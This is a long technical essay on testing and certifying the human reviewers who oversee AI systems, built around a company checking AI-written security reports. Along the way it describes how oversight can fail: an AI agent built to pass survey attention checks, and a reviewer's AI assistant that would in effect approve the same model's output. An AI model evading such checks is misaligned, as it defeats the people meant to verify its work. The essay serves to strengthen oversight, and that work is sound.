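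The best protection is an answer key that doesn't depend on opinion. The software company can use programs in which its engineers have planted a flaw, or old programs that attackers later broke into. Where the key has to rely on judgment, several specialists should answer independently before anyone writes it. In a pilot, Whitehouse and colleagues struggled to agree even on prompts in languages they spoke. After they clarified the guidelines and prompts, the share of paired ratings within one point of each other rose from 75% to 84% across those five languages, although it fell in Italian. If several strong candidates give the same "wrong" answer, the company should recheck the key before rejecting them.

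### Whether credentials predict accuracy

Knowledge of the subject clearly matters in some comparisons. Most people can't read an MRI scan, and *Counting on Consensus* concludes that experience and subject knowledge strongly affect the quality of ratings. But the company will mostly choose among people who already have the credential, and the evidence for comparisons within that group is much less encouraging.

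*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses the work of 186 doctors who marked whether AI answers to medical questions met stated criteria. In 22.5% of about 29,500 cases, doctors who marked the same answer disagreed. Most cases had two doctors, so if each case had one right verdict, the doctors were wrong at least 11% of the time on average. Some cases were probably ambiguous, which would lower this figure. Even so, a medical degree doesn't guarantee the error rate that the software company needs.

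Evidence from less specialised work is similar. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether education, political knowledge, news consumption or time spent predicted how well online workers classified texts, and found that none did so reliably. The sample was too small to reliably detect any but a large effect, so this is weak evidence that credentials are useless, but it doesn't support a company's reliance on them either.

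*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of more than 4,600 mental health clinicians and found that experience improved the accuracy of their judgments by only 0.12 standard deviations. At that effect size, a more experienced clinician would be more accurate than a less experienced one about 53% of the time. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, offered an explanation in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009): people develop reliable intuition when the situation contains regular cues and they get enough practice with feedback to learn them.

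If the software reviewer rejects a sound program, its engineers will complain and she will soon learn that she was wrong, but if she approves a flawed one, she may not find out for years, or ever. Ten years of reviewing could therefore teach her to avoid false rejections but do little to stop her approving flawed programs, which is the error that endangers customers. When assessing her experience, the company should ask how she found out about her mistakes as well as how long she has worked.

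### Whether entry tests predict accuracy

Entry tests do somewhat better if they are hard enough. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing*, Morinaga, Saito and colleagues (2020) gave online workers an easy or difficult entry test, then an easy or difficult task in the same field. Workers given the difficult test were more accurate on both tasks. The researchers also tried workers with the platform's "Masters" credential, which marks good past work. These workers did well on the easy task but were less accurate on the difficult one than people who had passed an entry test.

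A test can reject most candidates and still fail to identify the reliable ones. *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025) used an entry test to recruit people to label emotions in recorded speech. Only 40% passed the first version, yet the pilot suggested that it might not pick out reliable labellers. The researchers later replaced some of the recordings with ones that expressed stronger emotions, so that more people would pass, and concluded that stricter tests improve the data only marginally. If the software company makes its test easier, however, candidates may pass by spotting glaring flaws and then face subtle ones at work. At least some of the reports in the test should be as long and dense as the worst ones in the job.

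Companies seldom learn whether their entry test works, because they don't employ the people who fail it. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took an entry test, and the 145 who passed went on to mark the names of diseases in medical texts. Their average score was 0.764 on a scale that combines missed names and false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.130, so their performance still varied considerably. Nobody knows how the people who failed would have done. The software company can check its test by giving a few failed candidates the full set of known-answer cases. If they do as well as those who passed, the test is rejecting good applicants without selecting better ones.

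### Candidates who use AI

All these tests assume that the candidate does the work herself. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated from keystrokes and text that 33% to 46% of online workers asked to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. A follow-up by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated the share at around 30% when workers had no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use one, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

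AI systems have since become far more capable, and ordinary safeguards no longer stop them. Sean Westwood's *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025) describes an AI agent he built to fill in online surveys as if it were a person. It passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the trick questions that researchers use to catch careless respondents. These measurements concern summaries and surveys, and the rate of AI use among expert reviewers could be quite different. AI use could also be harder to detect there, because someone who only clicks "approve" or "reject" leaves no text to analyse.

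If the software reviewer secretly uses AI on her qualification test, the company measures her accuracy with an assistant but certifies her as if she had worked alone. Using it at work may be worse, because the assistant might be the same model that wrote the security report, or a closely related one, and would then be likely to overlook the same flaws. The company would believe it had an independent human check when the AI system was in effect approving its own work.

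A ban is hard to enforce on someone working from home. The company can at least supervise the qualification test, hold it on a computer with only the permitted tools, and ask the candidate to explain some of her verdicts aloud. It can later compare her supervised and unsupervised scores on similar cases, since much higher unsupervised scores suggest outside help. If an AI assistant makes reviewers better, it is safer to permit a particular one, name it in the certificate and test the reviewer while she uses it.

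### When no one person covers the task

If no candidate passes because the task requires more fields than anyone has mastered, the company can narrow what it asks of each person. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a method for questions with a fixed set of possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can still rule out heart disease.

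For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives the right answer. A "no" only rules out one option, but many such answers together reveal how accurate an AI system is. Suppose there are K options. When the AI system is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong options, and a randomly chosen ruling-out will hit that option one time in K − 1. If r is the share of the AI system's answers that specialists rule out, its accuracy is therefore

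1 − (K − 1) × r.

For example, if there are four options and specialists rule out 5% of the AI system's answers, the system is wrong about 15% of the time.

To match the precision of a given number of full answers, a company needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rulings-out, where K is the number of options and A is the AI system's accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and an accuracy of 80%, but 71 times with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%. When Yin and colleagues had an AI model sort Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the estimate from rulings-out alone had a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points. Combining the rulings-out with the few full answers available reduced it to about 6.5 points.

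No human specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers used the known answers to decide which options to rule out, so they never ruled out the right one. Real specialists sometimes will. If they do so in 10% of the cases in their field, with four options per question, an AI system that is 80% accurate will appear to be only about 73% accurate. Specialists therefore still need testing, though only on their own fields.

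The formula also gives the AI system's average accuracy, which isn't enough to decide whether to trust a particular answer. To approve a single report, the software company has to consult every specialist. It might divide its list of security requirements among five reviewers and release a program only if none of them objects. When a report is wrong in one field, only one reviewer can catch the mistake, so each may wrongly accept at most 5% of reports with errors in her field. Any of the five can block a sound program, so each may wrongly reject only about 2.1% of correct reports if 90% are to get through. These limits are demanding, but each reviewer has to know only one field. This division leaves nobody responsible for flaws that arise when two individually safe components interact, so the company must either assign those to someone or exclude them from its guarantee.

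### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

Neither article prescribes a test. The closest either comes to a numerical standard is a rule in Article 14 for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act doesn't specify how accurate these people must be or require their errors to be independent.

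The postponement to 2 December 2027 applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, likewise says the Act takes full effect in 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the regulation behind the postponement, 2026/1744, left the oversight duties unchanged. Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes largely cosmetic and argues that they mainly give Brussels more time. An organisation will have to work out from the task what "necessary competence" means for its own overseers.

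The US Mammography Quality Standards Act sets numerical requirements for doctors who interpret breast X-rays. A doctor needs a medical licence, either specialist certification or at least three months of training, and 60 hours of education in mammography. She must also have read 240 examinations under supervision within the previous six months. To stay qualified, she must read at least 960 every two years. If she falls below that, she must work under supervision again before she can read alone.

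An inspector can check all these numbers, but they measure practice rather than accuracy. US clinics must follow up positive readings and review the results, yet federal rules set no minimum for the share of cancers a doctor must find. Practice is also only partly linked to accuracy. Buist, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States*, found that radiologists who read more mammograms raised fewer false alarms but detected about the same share of cancers. This fits Kahneman and Klein's point about feedback. Screening finds roughly five cancers per 1,000 women, so a doctor who reads only the required 960 screening mammograms in two years will see about five cancers, too few for her to learn much or for anyone to measure how often she misses one.

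The software company could adopt a similar minimum to keep its reviewer in practice, and it would get more evidence from each case. If 10% of the AI system's reports are wrong, 240 supervised reviews would include about 24 wrong reports. If someone checked whether each report was correct, the company would have a first rough measure of her false-acceptance rate.

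## Testing accuracy on cases with known answers

Suppose the software company gives each applicant ten cases with known answers and accepts anyone who gets at least nine right. Someone who is right 70% of the time passes on about 15% of attempts, and someone who is right 90% of the time fails on about 26%. Even a perfect score proves little, because someone who is right only 74% of the time gets all ten right about once in twenty attempts.

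The central test in certification is the same exercise with enough cases and stricter rules. The company collects cases whose answers it can trust, makes the cases resemble the job, and keeps them secret. It decides what counts as a pass before anyone takes the test. After scoring the answers, it reports an upper limit on the candidate's error rate instead of a percentage correct.

### How many cases the test needs

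In the running example, the reviewer's execution reliability c must be at least 0.979. Each test case is therefore a single check. It consists of an item from the list of security requirements and the AI system's answer, and the company knows whether a correct check would pass or fail.

A reviewer whose accuracy is just below the standard has a probability of about 0.979ⁿ of judging n cases without a mistake. The company wants that probability to be at most 5%, which takes 143 cases using the unrounded requirement of 0.97915. If the company allows one mistake, it must add the probability of making exactly one, and it then needs 226 cases.

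If a candidate makes E mistakes in n cases, the same calculation gives the error rate u at which she would do this well or better only 5% of the time. Statisticians call u the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, upper bound. The pass rule in *Available Guardrails* (2026) is that u must not exceed the permitted error rate. If she makes no mistakes, u is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 143 cases without a mistake, u is 2.07%, just below the permitted 2.09%.

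A candidate who gets 141 of the 143 right scores 98.6%, which is above 0.979. But the 95% upper bound on her error rate is 4.3%, so her c could be as low as 0.957. At that level, the five-check review is guaranteed to accept only about 80% of true claims, below the 90% the company wants. The company should therefore record "at most 4.3% errors, with 95% confidence" and fail her.

Stricter standards need proportionally longer tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to safety tests of AI models and finds that it takes 299 cases without an error to show an error rate of at most 1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives a figure of 2,995 cases for 0.1%.

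The company can also work out in advance how likely a good candidate is to pass.

| Mistakes allowed | Cases needed | Passes if wrong 1 time in 100 | Passes if wrong 1 time in 200 | Passes if wrong 1 time in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 143 | 24% | 49% | 75% |
| 1 | 226 | 34% | 69% | 92% |
| 2 | 300 | 42% | 81% | 98% |

The shortest test rejects three out of four candidates whose error rate is half the maximum the standard permits. A test with about 810 cases and ten allowed mistakes would give those candidates an 80% chance of passing. A company with few applicants may find the longer test cheaper than losing good reviewers.

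A single count of mistakes can also hide a weakness. If only 14 of the 143 checks should fail, a candidate who gets everything right might still wrongly pass up to 19% of such checks in the long run. The company should score the two kinds separately, against the earlier limits of 2.1% for checks wrongly failed and 9.9% for checks wrongly passed. That takes 172 faultless cases, 143 that should pass and 29 that should fail. The second number matches NASA's 29 cracks because the requirement is almost the same. The company doesn't need to correct for using two tests, since anyone who misses either standard has less than a 5% chance of passing the test for it.

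All 172 should come from the worst conditions the protocol allows, because the bound that Zhang and colleagues require has to hold under those conditions too.

### Where the right answers come from

To measure c, the company needs to know only the result that a correct check would have given. A specialist with plenty of time can establish this, and sometimes a computer can. To test complete reviews, the company has to know whether the program meets every requirement on the list, which is much harder to establish.

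The most direct method is for engineers to plant flaws in programs they have already verified. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend this where natural errors are too rare, but point out that the test then measures detection only of the kinds of error planted. A flaw the engineers never thought of won't be among those planted, and might even be in a program they labelled sound.

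A computer-checked proof gives much more certainty, provided it proves the right statement. *Fyan* (2026), which describes a system for translating mathematical texts into a form computers can check, warns that a small mistranslation can leave a valid proof of a different theorem. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the security requirement, and many requirements will have no such proof.

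Later events can expose errors that everybody missed at the time. A 2016 report on forensic evidence by PCAST, a council that advised the US president on science, described how the FBI used DNA to re-examine hairs from its old cases. In 9 of the 80 cases where FBI examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable under the microscope, the hairs came from different people. No panel of hair examiners could have supplied the correct answers, because they all relied on the microscope.

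However, waiting for events is slow. According to *Look how far we have come*, a paper on training people to read mammograms, clinical audits can take several years to collect enough data to classify a reader. The evidence is also one-sided, because a successful attack proves that a program had a flaw, but the absence of an attack doesn't prove that it was sound.

The company has to rely on a panel of experts when it has no better way to establish the correct answer, but test designers can limit the panel to those cases. For the test set in *Surgical and Radiology Trainees’ Proficiency in Reading Mammograms*, a biopsy confirmed each cancer, while at least two senior radiologists had to agree that each healthy case was clear over two rounds of screening. The software company could similarly combine planted flaws with a panel.

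Breast screening also provides some evidence that known-answer tests predict performance at work. Everyone who reads screening mammograms in the UK must take part in PERFORMS, a scheme that provides a set of sixty test cases twice a year, as *Symposium Mammographicum 2023* (2023) explains. Yan Chen, Jonathan James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared the PERFORMS scores of 447 readers with their results from three years of real screening. Readers who found many cancers in real screening had scored significantly higher than readers who found few and recalled many healthy women. This difference between groups doesn't show how well a score predicts one person's error rate. Even a reader who got all sixty cases right would have an upper bound of 4.9% on their error rate.

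### When the answer key is wrong

Whenever the reviewer makes a mistake, either she disagrees with the answer key or the key is wrong too. Her true error rate is therefore at most the rate at which she disagrees with the key plus the key's error rate.

Suppose 1% of the answers in the key are wrong. A faultless run of 143 cases then shows only that she errs at most about 3.1% of the time, which is above the standard's limit. To meet the standard, she would have to agree with the key on 275 cases in a row. Even a perfect reviewer would do that only about 6% of the time, because she would disagree wherever the key was wrong. If the key's error rate may be as high as 2.1%, no test of any length can certify her by this reasoning, so the company has to improve the key first.

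Doubtful answers in the key limit the accuracy that oversight research can measure. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which tested people as judges of debates, estimated this limit at about 92.5% for its questions. Its judges reached 84% in debates between humans, but the key couldn't have shown that anyone met a higher standard, such as 97.9%. Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 mistakes by an AI judge on one set of questions and found that 6 of the questions were naturally ambiguous.

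PCAST advises against reclassifying errors after a test, as a tester might do when a candidate protests that her answer was right. Its report illustrates the problem with a 1978 study in which a trainee matched four hairs to a sample, three of them wrongly. He withdrew one wrong match after consulting other examiners, and two experienced examiners each ruled out a different one of the remaining two. A later US government document reported only one error.

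If the company rechecks the answer key only where a candidate disputes it, her score can only go up. The company should instead mix the disputed cases with cases where she agreed with the key, and send them all to specialists who don't know what she answered. If a case turns out to be ambiguous, the company should drop it for every candidate.

### Rules to fix before the test

*Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019) describes a testing regime with several faults that a company should avoid. American fingerprint examiners take proficiency tests of about a dozen items, and most people score 100%, so the answers usually don't distinguish experts from non-experts. Nobody controls the conditions either, so an answer may come from one examiner or from a group.

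The company should therefore supervise the test, use cases that no candidate has seen and never hand back the answers. The cases also have to be independent tests of skill. If engineers produce 143 checks by varying ten templates, a candidate who misunderstands one template may get fourteen checks wrong for the same reason, so the binomial calculation no longer applies.

Reviewers should have the same aids during the test as they have at work. In a worked example by Gan and Gan, which uses simulated figures, reviewers catch 91% of errors with an automated checker and 50% without it, at the same rate of false alarms. If the company expects its reviewer to keep working when her code-search tool breaks down, it also has to test her without the tool.

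The test also needs a rule for scoring "unsure" answers. In an FBI study of 169 fingerprint examiners that Luby and colleagues analyse, examiners answered "inconclusive" in 4,907 of 17,121 cases. The published error rates, about 0.1% for false matches and 7.5% for missed matches, exclude all of these cases, so an examiner could improve such a score by answering "inconclusive" on hard cases. In the software company's protocol, a check that the overseer can't complete doesn't pass. "Unsure" should therefore count as a mistake when the check should pass and as correct when it should fail.

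The number of cases must also stay fixed. Suppose a candidate makes one mistake in 143 cases, where the rule allows none, and the company lets her continue to 226, where the rule allows one. Each rule alone would pass a borderline candidate at most 5% of the time, but having two chances to pass raises that to about 7.5%. *Two Conformal Constructions* notes that anyone who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a sequential method, which is designed for repeated looks. Stopping early to fail someone is harmless, so the company can end a test as soon as the candidate has made too many mistakes to pass. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing automated control systems, similarly suggests adding cases only while a pass remains feasible.

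### Retakes and the best of many candidates

A person just below the standard has about a 5% chance of passing the test on a single attempt. With three attempts, each on fresh cases, her chance of passing at least once is about 14%. If twenty such people each take the test once, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of attempts. This works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the *union bound*). *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), about AI agents that reuse the same benchmark to improve themselves, splits its allowance for error between several bounds in this way. With this correction, each test needs 195 faultless cases instead of 143 for three attempts, and 285 for the best of twenty candidates.

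The company can save most of those cases by using a short test to pick one of the twenty candidates, then giving her the full test with new cases. Any luck she had in the short test won't help her in the full one, so the original 5% still applies. *READY or Not* (2026), on deploying AI agents in businesses, follows the same order when it selects an oversight policy and then tests it on cases that played no part in the choice.

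The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* illustrate the danger of skipping that step. The two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them. Even if one person had judged all 36 and had not been chosen for her score, the upper bound on her error rate would be 8%. Because these two were chosen for their results, their real error rates could well be higher than that bound suggests.

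If most applicants are weak, a large share of those who pass can still be below the standard. Suppose 100 people apply, of whom 10 make one mistake in 500 checks and 90 make one in 40. On the test that requires 143 checks without a mistake, about seven or eight of the strong applicants and two or three of the weak ones would pass. About a quarter of the certified reviewers would then be below the standard, although each weak applicant had less than a 3% chance of passing. Better screening beforehand or a stricter test would reduce this share.

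### Skill and leaning

A reviewer may approve wrong reports because she can't distinguish them from right ones, or because she needs too much evidence to reject anything. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task.

In the theory, every report leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. Wrong reports arouse more suspicion on average, but some right reports arouse more than some wrong ones. She rejects a report when her suspicion passes a threshold. Her *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the difference between her average suspicion of wrong reports and of right reports, measured in standard deviations. Her *criterion* is the position of the threshold, which shows whether she leans towards approval or rejection.

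To calculate both, let H be the share of wrong reports that she rejects and F the share of right reports that she rejects. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)],

where z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(95%) is 1.645. A negative criterion means that she leans towards rejection. (Researchers usually write the criterion as c, but it has nothing to do with execution reliability.)

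Consider two people who judge complete reports, one strict and one lenient.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reports approved | 2% | 18% |
| Right reports rejected | 18% | 2% |
| Accuracy on a test with half the reports wrong | 90% | 90% |
| d′ | 2.97 | 2.97 |
| Criterion | −0.57 | +0.57 |
| At work, per 1,000 reports of which 100 are wrong: | | |
| Flawed programs released | 2 | 18 |
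| Sound programs held back | 162 | 18 |
| Accuracy | 83.6% | 96.4% |

The two reviewers have identical test scores. At work, the lenient one looks far more accurate, yet she lets through nine times as many flawed programs as the other. A company that promoted reviewers for accuracy would choose the wrong one if it needed a guarantee about flawed programs.

Neither reviewer meets the targets of approving at most 5% of wrong reports and at least 90% of right ones. But both have the sensitivity (d′) that these targets require, which a formula from Gan and Gan gives as z(95%) + z(90%), or 2.93. If the strict reviewer relaxed until she approved 5% of wrong reports, she would reject only about 9% of right ones, so she needs advice on how strict to be, not more knowledge of security. A reviewer with a d′ of 2 couldn't meet the targets by changing how strict she is, because if she approved 5% of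 wrong reports, she would reject 36% of right ones.

Whether a checker should lean towards accepting or rejecting depends on the protocol. In *Fyan*, a false alarm only adds another round of translation, while a missed error goes unnoticed and spreads to every later proof that builds on it, so checkers should lean towards rejection. In the software company's review, a single failed check fails the whole report, so a reviewer should lean slightly towards passing each check, even though the company is most afraid of releasing flawed programs. If accuracy were the only aim, the best leaning would also depend on the AI system. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that people do better to accept more advice when the AI is more accurate than they are. But if the company has promised its customers a limit on false acceptance, it can't exceed that limit to gain accuracy.

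Leaning also changes with how information appears on the screen. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation demanded less evidence before accepting a theme than people without AI help, though overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. Those who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their threshold was no less affected by the recommendation. The participants were members of the public solving puzzles, so the size of the effect may not carry over to security reviews. The result is still a good reason to show the AI system's verdict during the test if reviewers will see it on the job.

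A test made up only of wrong reports would miss a shift toward rejecting correct ones. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five AI overseers recommendations that were either correct or contained a planted error, and varied how thoroughly the adviser claimed to have checked its work. The overseers rejected at least 99% of the errors throughout, but as the claims became more detailed, one overseer went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%.

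Sensitivity (d′) is better for diagnosis than for certification. With 100 wrong and 100 right cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ at about 0.25 in their example, so a measured value of 2.97 could easily belong to someone whose true value is 2.6. The formula for d′ also gives no finite value for a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, adding half a success and one case to each count, so that 29 out of 29 becomes 29.5 out of 30. The resulting d′ depends partly on the correction. The formula also assumes that suspicion varies as much for right reports as for wrong ones. The binomial bounds on the two error rates need neither the correction nor this assumption, so passing should depend on them.

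### Comparing reviewers who saw different cases

Secrecy and retakes force the company to keep writing new cases, and some sets will be harder than others. *Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimates the ability of each person and the difficulty of each case together. In the simplest, the Rasch model, a person with ability θ gets a case of difficulty b right with probability

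1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A candidate whose ability equals a case's difficulty has a 50% chance of judging it correctly. The chance is 88% if ability is 2 units higher, and the reviewer's standard of 97.9% corresponds to a gap of about 3.85 units. If two candidates both score 95% but one had cases that were a unit harder, the other would score only about 87% on those harder cases.

In the FBI's fingerprint study, each examiner saw about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. Luby and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to the results and found that examiners with nearly identical scores, between 94% and 96%, differed substantially in estimated ability because some had received harder pairs. They could compare the examiners because the sets of pairs overlapped. The software company would also have to repeat some cases from one set to the next, which would make those cases harder to keep secret.

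The model assumes that a single ability explains each person's results, that a case that is hard for one person is hard for everyone, and that answers are otherwise independent. Security work may well violate these assumptions. If one reviewer is strong on cryptography and another on access control, they will find different cases hard, and a single number will misrepresent both. Patterns in the results that the fitted model doesn't explain can reveal the problem. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) looks for such patterns in human annotators and AI judges. A reviewer who repeatedly fails cases that should be easy for someone of her ability probably has a blind spot.

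The basic model also treats all correct answers the same, so it doesn't separate skill from leaning unless the company analyses right and wrong reports separately. More flexible models can include a separate term for each influence. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes regression models that estimate the effects of the grader and the item being graded at the same time, with a range of plausible values for each.

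All these models need many people and many answers. Some of them, including the version Luby and colleagues used, pull each person's estimate towards the group average when there is little data about her. That makes estimates more accurate overall, but it makes a weak reviewer among strong colleagues look better than she is. The company can use the models to build test sets of equal difficulty and to rank its applicants, but it should certify a reviewer only on her own mistakes.

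## Testing whether overseers know when they may be wrong

Suppose a candidate judges 400 checks with known answers and gets 14 wrong. The 95% upper bound on her error rate is 5.4%, above the 2.1% that the software company permits, so she fails. But if she was unsure about most of those 14, the company could change the protocol so that she hands every check she is unsure about to a specialist and decides the rest. She might well meet the standard on the checks she keeps.

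*Escalation*, or handing doubtful cases to someone else, works only if the overseer tends to be unsure about the cases she gets wrong. One overseer may be more accurate than another but worse at recognizing when she may be wrong, so the company has to test this ability separately.

### Scoring stated confidence

With each verdict, the candidate states how likely she thinks it is to be right, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The company groups her verdicts by stated confidence, calculates what share of each group was right, and plots those shares against stated confidence to get a *calibration curve*. If she is perfectly calibrated, 90% of the verdicts she was 90% sure of are right, and the curve follows the diagonal. If only 70% of those verdicts are right, she is overconfident and the curve lies below the diagonal there.

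The *Brier score* condenses her answers into one number. It is the average squared difference between her stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if her verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong, so lower scores are better. An overseer who is always 90% sure and is right 70% of the time scores

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

She would get the same score by saying 50% every time. By saying 70% she would score 0.21, the best score possible with a fixed answer, so she does best by stating what she believes.

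In 1973 Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, split the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty.

*Calibration error* is the average squared gap between an overseer's stated confidence and the share of her verdicts that were right at that confidence level. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between the share right at each level and the share right overall, so it is high when her confident verdicts are right much more often than her doubtful ones. *Uncertainty* depends only on her overall accuracy. For someone who is right 70% of the time, it is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21.

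Each of the four overseers below is right 70% of the time. The last column gives the *AUC*, the probability that an overseer is more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that an overseer's confidence is no help in telling which of her verdicts are right.

| What the overseer says | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | AUC |
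|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Always 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on the half of cases where she is right 90% of the time, 50% on the half where she is right 50% of the time | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 100% on the first of those halves, 90% on the second | 0.085 | 0.04 | 0.255 | 0.74 |

The overseer who always says 70% is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for escalation because the company can only escalate all of her cases or none. The overseer who says 100% or 90% has the worst Brier score of the four, yet the company can escalate the cases where she says 90% and keep the other half, on which she is right 90% of the time. Escalation therefore depends on resolution. Calibration matters when someone takes the stated number at face value, as in an untested rule that anything below 95% needs a second look.

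Resolution is hard to measure in good overseers because they make so few mistakes. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) calculated AUCs for people who took a six-question test, but had to leave out about 43% of its 704 participants because they got everything right or everything wrong. A candidate who makes two mistakes in 300 checks gives the company almost no evidence about whether her doubts are informative. The company can use unusually hard cases to find out, but it should set the escalation threshold under the same conditions as her main test.

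### Experts who estimate quantities

To set its pass mark, the company had to estimate what share of the AI system's reports might be wrong, and it may want to ask several security experts. Roger Cooke's *classical model*, from the 1980s, is a method for scoring such experts and combining their estimates.

Alongside the real questions, the experts answer *seed questions* from their own field, whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These create four intervals. If she is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values will fall into them.

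Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that determine an expert's weight. The first is a calibration score. With N seed questions, let sᵢ be the share of true values that fell into interval i and pᵢ the expected share. The organisers calculate

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

and look up the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom would be at least this large. The result is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do as badly as this one did. If 20 true values fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 into the four intervals, the score is 0.62. If they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, half of them lie outside ranges that should have contained 90%, and the score is about 0.0001.

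The second score, for information, rewards narrow ranges, since an expert could otherwise avoid missing the true value by giving ranges too wide to be useful. Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her calibration score falls below a cutoff. The combined answer is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

Experts' scores differ widely. In *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications from 2006 to March 2015 and found that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate. According to *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of those studies. But that comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weights.

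A fairer test uses some seed questions to set the weights and the others to score the combined answer. When 80% of the questions were used to set the weights, performance weighting still scored higher than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies on calibration multiplied by information. The advantage came from narrower ranges, because its calibration was somewhat worse.

Critics and defenders of the model disagree about how to split the questions. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, left out one question at a time and found that combining experts by either method beat relying on the best one. However, leaving out single questions puts performance weights at a disadvantage. In the example above, leaving out a question whose true value fell outside the expert's range raises her calibration score from 0.62 to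 0.81, while leaving out one whose true value fell in a middle interval lowers it to about 0.55. She therefore gets the most weight on the questions she missed. Small training sets, on the other hand, contain too little evidence to distinguish good experts from bad ones.

A more basic objection is that seed questions may not resemble the real ones. Taking them from the experts' own field reduces this risk, but nobody can rule it out while the real answers are unknown. Equal weighting doesn't avoid the problem, since it gives experts who failed the seed questions as much weight as those who passed.

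The software company could use the model to combine estimates but shouldn't use its calibration score as a certificate. The score is calculated on the assumption that the expert is well calibrated unless her answers provide evidence against it, so a short test favours her. With four questions and one true value in each interval, she scores 0.25, while the same even spread over 20 questions scored 0.0001. In the binomial test from the previous section, too little evidence counts against the candidate, as it should when customers' safety depends on her.

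### Choosing an escalation threshold

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method for deciding when to accept an AI model's verdict about which of two texts people would prefer. They collect verdicts on cases where they know the human majority's choice, and record the model's confidence in each. Starting from a very high confidence threshold, they calculate the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate among verdicts above it. They then lower the threshold step by step as long as the bound stays within the permitted error rate.

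The software company can apply the same procedure to the candidate who got 14 of 400 checks wrong. The figures in this table are invented.

| Keep checks she is at least this sure of | Checks kept | Mistakes among them | Upper bound on error rate | Within the 2.1% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 180 | 0 | 1.7% | Yes |
| 95% | 260 | 1 | 1.8% | Yes |
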